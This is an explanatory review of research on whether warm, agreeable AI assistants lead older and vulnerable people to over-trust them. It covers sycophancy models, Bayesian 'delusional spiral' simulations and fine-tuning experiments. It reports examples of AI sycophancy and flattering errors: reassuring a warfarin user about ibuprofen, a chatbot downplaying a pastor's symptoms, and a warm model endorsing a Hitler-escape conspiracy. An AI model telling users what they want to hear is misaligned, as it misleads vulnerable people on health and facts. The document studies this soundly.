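# Over-trust in warm and agreeable AI assistants among older and vulnerable users

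## What the worry is and the terms it uses

Over-trust in an AI assistant means trusting it more than its reliability warrants. Researchers who study ageing, human–computer interaction and AI safety worry particularly that people over-trust assistants because developers have made them sound kind, supportive and agreeable. Critics argue that this manner leads people to accept the assistant's mistakes unchecked and to rely on it more than is good for them, and that older, isolated, ill or distressed people are harmed most. These assistants include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants in the home, and companion chatbots such as Replika, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

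Suppose an 81-year-old woman who lives alone takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wakes with a sore back. She asks the AI assistant in her kitchen whether she can also take ibuprofen. It replies that it is sorry she is in pain, that she is wise to ask, and that the two medicines are safe to take together. She does not call the pharmacist. The answer is wrong, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

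The woman is invented, but warm models do produce answers of this kind. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that five language models made more errors after being trained for warmth. The paper's project page gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, while a warmer model may treat coughing as an interesting response to one. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, written by Yarza Navarro-Schär for the MIT AgeLab, a research group on ageing, describes a Florida lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In it, a pastor accuses the company of letting the chatbot repeatedly class his symptoms as harmless and support his decision to stay at home. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the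 lung.

### The argument as a chain

Critics rarely set the whole argument out in one place. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Developers make assistants warm because users like warm assistants.
2. Warmth makes users like the assistant more and trust it more.
3. People who trust an assistant check its answers less.
4. They therefore accept its errors, and with time they come to depend on it.
5. People who are already vulnerable suffer most.

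Each step is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence, because any one could be false even if the others are true. For instance, people might trust a kind voice more without becoming less careful, or they might check answers less but come to no harm because the answers are right.

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) describe most of this worry at the start of *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, their study of voice assistants for older adults. They write that designers often make such assistants highly agreeable to promote engagement, which can "unintentionally reduce critical scrutiny and promote overreliance", with users relying on the assistant because it sounds polite. This is a premise of their study, not a result. Their experiment collected ratings, in which older adults judged the more agreeable assistant to be more trustworthy but no more intelligent.

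Two earlier experiments are cited for the premise that a warm, agreeable chatbot gains more trust, but neither supports it very well. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, measured users' trust in a chatbot that discussed driverless cars. Trust fell when the chatbot both flattered people and shifted its opinion towards theirs, but rose when it shifted its opinion in a neutral tone. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave students a hard quiz and a simulated chatbot that was wrong on 30% of the questions. Contrary to the premise, students with the polite version accepted fewer of its false answers (20%, against 25% for the neutral version), and the two groups reported about the same trust. The politeness was only a couple of phrases such as "with respect", which is very different from a voice that comforts a lonely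 person, so the result does not refute the worry either.

Some links have much more support than others. Few would dispute that developers aim for warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to keep a "warm relationship" with users. Chatbots also still make errors. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein calls them "plausibility engines" and lists user satisfaction among the things their makers optimize for.

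Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was wrong half the time. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already held; some checked regardless and others never saw the need. Trust went with less checking, but this was largely trust in chatbots that people had before the conversation began. The harm from warmth was instead that people agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's.

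There is also some evidence that false answers can affect a decision like the one in the kitchen. In the experiments in *When Hallucinations Travel*, participants chose a medication after reading standard information and an AI reply. In the first experiment, with 295 participants, more severe falsehoods in the reply shifted people's understanding of a risk. The experiments varied the falsehoods but not the friendliness of the reply, so they help explain how people accept errors but don't show what warmth adds.

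### Where the ideas come from

People worried about trusting a machine because it seems friendly, and about relying on one without checking it, long before language models. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot* describes as the first chatbot. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program searched a typed sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence up around it and fitted the pieces into a stock frame. When a user typed that she was depressed, it replied that it was sorry to hear it. Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask naive questions without seeming ignorant; the speaker assumes a purpose behind them, and so keeps a "sense of being heard and understood". He saw a danger that people who believed the program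 understood them might easily come to believe its judgment was sound. The concern about unchecked reliance comes from the study of autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed why people misuse such machines. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground; some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See concluded that designers should aim for trust that matches what the machine can do, which they called calibration.

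### Tone and agreement

Warmth is a style that signals kindness, care and good will through tone, praise, empathy or politeness, as in "I'm sorry your back hurts." Agreeableness is one of the "Big Five" personality traits psychologists use to describe people. Mathur and colleagues cite a standard definition of it as being kind, sympathetic, cooperative, warm, honest and considerate. For an assistant, the term refers to how its wording expresses this trait. For example, "It might be a good moment for your tablets" is more agreeable than "You've forgotten your tablets again."

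The everyday sense of "agreeable" causes confusion because an assistant can have the psychological trait of agreeableness without agreeing with people. Psychologists include honesty in the trait, so an assistant that comforts people with falsehoods falls short of it, even if it sounds pleasant.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, such as endorsing a false belief or a bad decision. If the woman had said she was sure ibuprofen was fine, and the assistant had agreed because she was sure, that would have been sycophancy. Sun and Wang separate sycophancy from tone by distinguishing a chatbot's stance (what it says) from its demeanor (how it says it). A reply can therefore be warm without being sycophantic, and the reverse is also possible. For example, "That's a sensible question, and please don't take them together" is warm but corrects her, while "Yes, you are right, take both"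 is sycophantic but not especially warm.

Warmth and agreement often occur together. In an example from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. An experiment that only compared this kind of reply with a plain correction could not show whether the sympathy or the agreement had influenced people. The distinction also matters for remedies, because an assistant can stop endorsing false beliefs and still be warm.

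### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, where the woman might give her assistant four out of five for dependability. Reliance means acting on the system's output, as she does when she swallows the tablet. Some studies only ask people whether they would follow the advice, which is a weaker measure of reliance.

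Lee and See argue that beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes what a person intends to do, and circumstances determine whether the person does it. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not fully determine it. A person may follow an assistant they doubt because the pharmacy is shut, or ring a daughter out of habit even though they trust the assistant. A trusting disposition does not always mean carelessness. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the comparison group. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice and argues that trust scores do not show whether people rely on such advice appropriately. A finding that warmth raises trust therefore does not establish that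 warmth causes mistakes.

A rise in trust is also not harmful in itself. Suppose the woman expects her assistant to be right about medicines 60 times in 100, and it is right 95 times. If a kinder voice raises her expectation to 90, her calibration has improved, and she will worry less about good advice. If the assistant is right only 70 times in 100, the same rise takes her from mild distrust into over-trust. Her questionnaire answers would look identical in both cases, so a researcher has to know how reliable the system is before calling a level of trust excessive.

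A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong answers that the user catches, then the share of answers that mislead her is

*e* × (1 − *c*).

If 4 answers in 100 are wrong and she catches half of them, she acts on 2 wrong answers. If warmth makes her less careful, so that she catches only a quarter, she acts on 3. If training for warmth also doubles the errors to 8 in 100, she acts on 6. These numbers are invented, but they show that warmth could do harm by making the user less careful, the model less accurate, or both. They also show that if *e* is zero, failing to check does her no harm.

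Reliability also varies from task to task. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between the functions of a machine. The assistant uses the same friendly voice for pill reminders and for answers about warfarin, but a year of correct reminders gives the woman little reason to believe those answers.

### Overreliance and dependence

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, typically without checking it, as in the case of the woman's tablet. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output, as she would have done if the assistant had warned her correctly and she had ignored it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, which distinguishes it from trust.

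Dependence, which takes longer to form, is a lasting pattern in which a person needs the system, has difficulty stopping, or lets it replace other people or their own judgment. An example is a widower who consults a companion chatbot about every letter he receives, no longer rings his sister, and grows anxious when the service is down. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues use "overdependence" for the habit of using a system in place of one's own judgment and learning. They also describe an emotional form, in which attachment to a chatbot may displace human ties. They write that overreliance and overdependence can reinforce each other, but that each can also arise alone.

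Overreliance and dependence can occur separately. A person can accept one disastrous answer from an assistant she has never used before, and a widower can depend on a chatbot that has never told him anything false. More accurate models should reduce the harm from overreliance, but they may not reduce dependence. They could conceivably deepen it, since people have fewer reasons to turn elsewhere when a system is nearly always right. The two problems also require different methods of study. A half-hour experiment can show whether people accept wrong answers, but not whether they find it hard to stop using the assistant.

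### Why "older" does not mean "vulnerable"

A vulnerable user is someone at higher risk of harm because of a lasting condition or a passing state. Age alone does not make someone vulnerable. According to Think Global Health, a third of older adults in the United States report loneliness and a fourth are socially isolated, so neither is true of most older adults. Mathur and colleagues warn that older adults are "not a homogeneous user group". Their 70 participants were between 60 and 83 years old and came from an online research panel, and most had already used voice assistants. We can learn something about age from this group, but rather little about dementia or isolation.

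Age itself may play a part. Natalie Ebner, who studies elder fraud at the University of Florida, told Think Global Health that older adults have more "truth bias" than younger ones, meaning they more readily take what others say as true. But she was speaking mainly of scams, where a criminal intends to deceive, and her point may not apply to a well-meant assistant that makes a mistake. Yarza Navarro-Schär treats how over-trust varies with age as an open question.

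Vulnerability can come from lasting conditions, such as cognitive impairment and long isolation, or from passing states, such as grief, acute distress and the fright of a new diagnosis. Passing states can affect anyone; a healthy man of forty is vulnerable in the week after his wife's death. To test how models respond to vulnerability, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher added expressions of feeling, such as sadness, to users' questions, which represents a passing state but not the person's age or health. A family can set up an assistant in advance to protect a father with dementia, but the assistant may be able to detect a passing state only from what someone types or says at the time.

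## Theories of why a friendly machine might be trusted too much

Three psychological theories could explain why people might believe an assistant more than they should because it sounds kind. All three predate today's chatbots, and they differ on when a friendly manner should matter. More recently, economists and cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of sycophancy in which agreement can mislead even people who reason perfectly.

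### Treating a machine like a person

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed the "computers are social actors" theory in the 1990s. It holds that people apply the same social rules to machines as they do to one another. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people in the original experiments returned a computer's politeness, judged computers by gender stereotypes and favoured a computer on their own team. They did so even while denying that computers deserved such treatment, which suggests that they acted more from habit than from belief.

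On this theory, the woman who asked about ibuprofen will respond to a caring voice roughly as she would to a caring person, even if she doesn't think the assistant cares about her. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) points out that people may follow social rules with a computer without believing that it has feelings. She may feel that checking its answer would be a little rude.

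It is less clear how well the theory holds today. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports the first direct replication of the politeness experiment, in which people were no longer polite to a desktop computer when they reviewed its performance. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats this as a limit on the theory but considers the theory's core assumption still valid. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. People trusted the two about equally but found the artificial partner less likeable and less competent. The participants were 29 years old on average, so the result is weak evidence about older people.

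Even if the theory is right that people treat assistants like people, it does not predict over-trust by itself. Many people would ignore medical advice from a kind neighbour, so we still need to know how people decide whether to believe a kind person.

### Liking, believing and thinking it through

The stereotype content model, originally a theory about social groups, holds that people judge a group's warmth (whether it means well) separately from its competence (whether it can do what it sets out to do). Researchers now apply the model to machines too. It implies that saying "I'm sorry your back hurts" should make an assistant seem warmer but no more competent, so people might like a warm assistant without believing it. This would fit the finding that older adults judged a more agreeable voice assistant more trustworthy but no more intelligent, although people who call an assistant trustworthy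 may mean only that it seems to have good intentions. However, judgments of warmth and competence can still influence each other. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites earlier work in which perceived warmth affected trust in AI more strongly than perceived competence did.

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion that describes two ways people change their minds. People who think an argument through, which the theory calls "elaboration", follow the central route and judge the argument on its quality. People who lack the motivation or ability to do this follow the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as whether the speaker seems pleasant or sure. A warm tone should therefore matter little to a retired pharmacist who asks about warfarin, but a good deal to someone who is tired, in pain and unfamiliar with the subject. The theory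 also holds that opinions changed by the peripheral route tend not to last, so it explains a single mistake more easily than a lasting dependence, unless the person encounters the same warm tone every day.

The theories make different predictions about what happens when an assistant praises the user, for example by beginning every reply with "Great question!" If people treat machines as social partners, they should respond to the compliment with good will. If they judge warmth and competence separately, the compliment should not make the answer more credible. People who are paying attention may decide that the machine is trying to win them over and become more guarded. Something like this may have happened in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where a warm tone on its own made an assistant less persuasive. There is therefore no general psychological law that friendliness produces belief.

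### Why older or isolated people might be more susceptible

Three hypotheses could explain why older or isolated people would be at greater risk of trusting a friendly assistant too much. Researchers developed them to explain how people respond to liars, pets and television presenters, not how they respond to an assistant's mistakes.

One possible reason is truth bias, a readiness to believe others, which Natalie Ebner described to Think Global Health. According to truth-default theory, which *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* describes, this readiness is usually sensible because most people are honest most of the time and constant suspicion would do more harm than the occasional deception. The evidence that truth bias strengthens with age is mixed. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, 119 younger and older adults judged whether people were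 lying. The older group showed a moderately stronger truth bias but could tell lies from truth as well as the younger group. However, *Deception detection, transmission, and modality in age and sex* reports a similar truth bias in students and older adults.

Another hypothesis is that unmet social need leads people to trust a friendly machine too much. According to a well-known theory of anthropomorphism, people are more likely to see human qualities in nonhuman things when they lack company. There is some support for this. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* describes a study in which people who felt cut off from others were more likely to call pets thoughtful and sympathetic. In *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, Zou and Huang (2026) showed 372 Chinese adults aged 65 and over videos in which AI-generated characters spoke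 to viewers like family. Lonelier viewers felt more strongly that the characters were present and felt more empathy for them. However, the study only surveyed people after they watched the videos, so it cannot show that loneliness caused these responses, and nobody chatted with the characters.

In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, lonelier adults anthropomorphised more, but so did adults with more social ties. Zou and Huang note that lonely people tend to be distrustful and withdrawn face to face. They suggest that a character on a screen may escape this distrust because it cannot reject anyone. Even if that is right, users can feel that a character is present without believing its advice about medication. Unmet need seems to explain attachment, and so dependence, better than it explains overreliance.

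The remaining hypothesis is that these users are less able to check what an assistant tells them. Poor eyesight, memory problems or unfamiliarity with search engines could make it harder to look an answer up, and someone who lives alone has fewer people to ask. This is plausible, but the closest evidence is about detecting lies. *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training* cites studies in which older adults were worse than younger ones at spotting lies, and attributes this largely to difficulty reading facial expressions. That difficulty should not matter with a text or voice assistant, which has no face to read.

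### Errors made and errors accepted

The earlier formula for misleading answers can also be written with the share of errors a user accepts, in place of the share she catches:

accepted errors = error rate × share of errors accepted.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plain assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and people accept 60% of those errors. Accepted errors are then 6% of all answers. If the assistant gets 20% wrong after training for warmth, and its manner leads people to accept 70% of those errors, accepted errors rise to 14% of all answers.

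Most of that increase comes from the assistant's lower accuracy. If only the error rate had changed, the figure would have been 12%; if only people's acceptance had changed, it would have been 7%. An experiment that shows people the same wrong answers in a warm and a plain tone can detect only the rise in acceptance from 60% to 70%, while a test of models without users can detect only the rise in errors from 10% to 20%. Either method could underestimate the effect of warmth.

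The formula also helps explain the claim that vulnerable people suffer most. Suppose a man with memory problems accepts 90% of an assistant's errors, whatever its tone. If training for warmth doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%, the errors he accepts rise from 9% to 18% of all answers. That 9-point increase is larger than the 8-point increase in the example above, even though warmth has no effect on how readily he accepts errors. Warm assistants can therefore harm vulnerable people more than others, even if vulnerable people are no more easily charmed.

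### What agreement is worth as evidence

Sycophancy needs separate treatment because agreement can mislead people who pay no attention to tone. Suppose a woman suspects, with 50% confidence, that her new tablets are causing her headaches, and she asks an adviser. An honest but fallible adviser would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 30% if she were wrong. A sycophant would agree 95% of the time if she were right and 90% if she were wrong.

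Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a belief in response to evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong).

Each agreement from the honest adviser multiplies her odds by 80/30, or about 2.67, while each one from the sycophant should multiply them by only 95/90, or about 1.06. If the agreements are independent, each resting on fresh evidence, her confidence should change as follows.

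| Agreements heard | If the adviser is honest | If the adviser is a sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 51% |
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 3 | 95% | 54% |

A user who mistakes a sycophant for an honest adviser will be about 95% confident in her suspicion after three agreements, when the evidence justifies about 54%. Her only error is her assumption about the adviser. If her suspicion is false, the sycophant will still agree three times in a row 73% of the time, compared with less than 3% for an honest adviser. If she thinks the two kinds of adviser are equally likely, three agreements should raise her confidence to about 64%. A sycophant's disagreement is much stronger evidence than its agreement. One disagreement should halve the odds she gives her suspicion, which cancels about 13 agreements.

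### Spirals and false discoveries

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, extend this kind of reasoning to a long conversation. Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe, and begins at 50%. In the simulation vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

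1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial reply reports one at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. A number π sets the share of replies that are sycophantic.
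4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule: p(H | reply) ∝ p(reply | H) × p(H), where H is the claim and she works out p(reply | H) from her own picture of how the chatbot chooses its replies.

A "naive" user assumes that every reply is impartial. Each report in favour of the false belief multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, so twelve more reports for it than against it will take her past 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy, and defined a catastrophic delusional spiral as passing 99% within 100 rounds. Such spirals almost never occurred with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common once 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became sure of the false belief. A chatbot that made up evidence at random did less damage, because the made-up evidence did not follow the user's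 opinions.

Two remedies helped without solving the problem. The first was to forbid the chatbot to invent anything. It could still choose which truth to report, and with two pieces of evidence, at least one will favour the false belief 64% of the time, compared with 40% for one picked at random. Someone leaning towards the falsehood will therefore hear more true facts for it than against it. The second remedy was to inform the user how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. The informed user estimated the share of sycophantic replies as she went along. She spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when that share was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the flattery was so regular that she usually noticed it. With both remedies in place, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot once the share reached 20%. Selected truths deceived the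 informed user more often than inventions did, probably because the selection was harder to spot.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, get a similar result from a simpler model. Their user has seen some initial data d₀ and is trying to work out a rule. She picks a hypothesis h* with a probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples from the real world, and over time these would lead her to the truth. A sycophantic one replies with an example d₁ of the kind she would see if h* were true, which she mistakes for independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses she might pick and the examples she might get, her belief in any hypothesis h does not move:

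E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Users who keep receiving examples that fit their own hypotheses grow surer of them, but as a group they learn nothing. If 70 in 100 favour a false explanation at the start, about 70 will still favour it at the end.

An experiment tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three were even. Most people think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence. When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose them and 8.4% when a chatbot told to confirm their guesses did. Confidence fell by 57 points out of 100 with the random sequences, but rose by 5 with the unmodified chatbot and by nearly 10 with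 the confirming one.

The chatbot told to confirm guesses gave only sequences that fit the rule, so it misled people without any false examples. In another group, whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking, 11.8% found the rule. That is no worse than with the unmodified version, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the enthusiasm. However, the task was a five-minute number game with nothing at stake, and more people dropped out of the random condition than out of the others before giving a final confidence rating.

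### Users who see through it

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, are more optimistic. In their model, the chatbot's message combines an unbiased assessment of the evidence with a bias towards what the user already believes. The user does not know the exact size of this bias, but she knows its usual size and subtracts that. If a chatbot gives her business plan 9 out of 10, and she has learned to take off 2 points for flattery, she treats the answer as a 7. Two people who lean in opposite directions will then both move towards the same evidence. In this model, sycophancy distorts decisions only when there is more of it than people expect.

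In an experiment on whether chatbots bring people's decisions closer together or drive them apart, 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest or to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version removed most of this effect but did not drive people apart. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

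The experiment is good evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice always makes people more extreme. It measured averages after short chats, so it is weaker evidence against spirals, which may be rare and take many hours. However, for decisions with no correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot left people more confident than the ordinary one did. People who used AI less than once a week also converged less, as one would expect if they had not yet learned to discount flattery. Older people who are new to chatbots might be in the same position, though Think Global Health reports that nearly eight in ten older Americans have already used AI in some way.

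Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that flattery makes criticism easier to accept and found none, which counts against one common defence of it.

All of these models take the chatbot's sycophancy as given. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, ask why a company would produce it even if agreement itself earned no reward. In their model, a company wants its assistant to seem as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the benchmarks it advertises. If users checked every answer equally often, the company would do best to exaggerate how far the assistant's answers differ from users' beliefs, because a well-informed adviser's answers differ more from what people already think. But if users are sufficiently more likely to check surprising answers, the company does better by moving some answers towards what users believe. Say a user expects a repair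 to cost $1,000 and the assistant's best estimate is $2,000. An answer of $1,500 is less likely to make her seek a second quote. In terms of the formula above, a user is most likely to accept errors that match her beliefs.

### Where real users differ

These models assume that users know more than real people do. The woman with the headaches knew exactly how often each kind of adviser agrees, but nobody has such figures for the assistant they use at home. She also heard three independent opinions, whereas three agreeable replies in one chat are often the same opinion in different words. Anyone who counts such replies separately will become too confident, even if the chatbot is honest.

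Real people also change their minds more slowly than an ideal reasoner would. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who watched an AI succeed and fail revised their estimates of its accuracy by about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. This slowness could delay a user's spiral, but it could also prolong their trust in a chatbot that fails. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That seems too strong, because a person who ignores everything the chatbot says will never spiral.

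None of the models includes warmth. They show how agreement could mislead someone, whether the machine is warm or cold. They also leave out the pleasure of being told one is right, which may keep people talking to a chatbot they already suspect of flattery.

In the spiral simulation, the user hears only from the chatbot. Most people also get information from a spouse, a doctor or a newspaper that can contradict their beliefs, so they should be safer than the simulation implies. The simulation is most realistic for someone who lives alone and seldom talks to anyone else.

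## Experiments on models: what training for warmth does to accuracy

Researchers can test whether warmth makes an assistant less accurate without involving users. They train a model to be warmer, ask the old and new versions the same questions, and compare how many each gets wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues did this in their April 2026 *Nature* paper. Their results are the main evidence that warmth raises an assistant's error rate, although a later experiment casts doubt on whether warmth was the cause.

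### Making a model warmer

The experiment used five models from 2024: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The first four are open models that anyone can download and modify, and GPT-4o is a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned each model, meaning they continued its training on a small set of example replies until it wrote more like the examples.

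The examples came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. The researchers selected 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, balanced across types of request such as factual questions, advice and computer code. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with instructions to add empathy, reassurance and words like "we", validate the user's feelings, and leave the facts unchanged. They compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that GPT-4o had followed these instructions.

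To check that the training had made the models warmer, the researchers used a formula that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". After training, the text from all five models scored closer to the "friend" wording. Human raters also judged the trained models warmer than the originals.

The test questions had clear right answers. TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative) supplied 500 each, and another 125 were about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of 235, its marks matched one human marker's 90% of the time and another's 86%.

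Each question also came in versions where the user added a personal remark, such as that nothing was going right lately, that they admired the model, or that their career depended on the answer. In half of the versions, the user also stated a false belief about the answer.

### More errors, especially with sad or mistaken users

On plain questions, the original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warm models got more wrong on every task. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 percentage points, or about 60% relative to the original models' error rate.

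One of the disinformation questions asked whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina. The warm version of Mistral-Small invited the user to explore this intriguing piece of history together. It then wrote that many people believe he escaped, that declassified American documents support the idea, and that some of his staff claimed to have seen him alive after the war.

The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to about 5 points. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. False beliefs also led the original models to make errors, so this figure covers only the warm models' additional errors. When the user both stated a false belief and expressed emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

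The results behind these averages differ widely between models. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives results for each model. The table shows the increase in each model's error rate after warmth training, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
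|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, and the announcement by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) for the Oxford Internet Institute describes warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". Only half of the gaps in the table reach 10 points, and none of GPT-4o's do, so neither figure describes the usual effect. Still, GPT-4o's error rate on plain questions rose by about half, from about 8% before the training to 12% after it.

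The effect of a user's sadness also varied by model. It greatly widened the gap for three models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The original models' accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points when the user was sad, so in this experiment sadness added much risk only when combined with warmth training, and only in some models.

### Ruling out other explanations

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether something other than warmth had caused the errors.

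Ibrahim and colleagues first gave the models two standard tests, MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so the training had not made the models less capable in general. It is a little odd that the warm models mostly kept their MMLU scores but gave worse answers about medicine and trivia, possibly because MMLU is multiple-choice, whereas an open conversation leaves more room to hedge or agree with the user. They suggest something similar but say they do not know which features of a task matter.

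Weakened safety training, which fine-tuning sometimes causes, does not appear to explain the errors, because warm and original models refused at similar rates on a test of harmful requests. The length of the replies also explained little. Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but the effect of warmth was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

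The most important check was to train models to be cold. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a direct, unemotional style, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the result. If fine-tuning on these conversations was harmful in itself, the cold models should have got worse too, but their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They also made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. The 2025 version included this check for only two models, so adding GPT-4o strengthens the published case. The published title is nonetheless more cautious, with "can reduce accuracy" in place of "makes them less reliable".

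Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm without training them for it. Accuracy fell in many cases, but the effects were smaller and less consistent than with training. When users stated false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. On plain questions, the instruction made Llama-70b about 4 points more accurate. A company that adds a friendly instruction to a good model may therefore lose little or no accuracy, depending on the model.

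### Was it the warmth or the training replies?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, point out that the experiment lacked a comparison with models trained on the original ShareGPT replies, since GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold ones. ShareGPT consists largely of long conversations, which are quite unlike short factual questions, so training on them might make a model worse at such questions whatever the tone.

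Shi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained one copy of each on the unedited replies and another on warm rewrites. Training on the unedited replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama's score on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. DeepSeek's score on MedQA fell from 68% to 58% with the unedited replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Across the three models and the four question sets that both teams used, the warm copy did worse than the copy trained on unedited replies in four of twelve comparisons, and never by more than 4 points.

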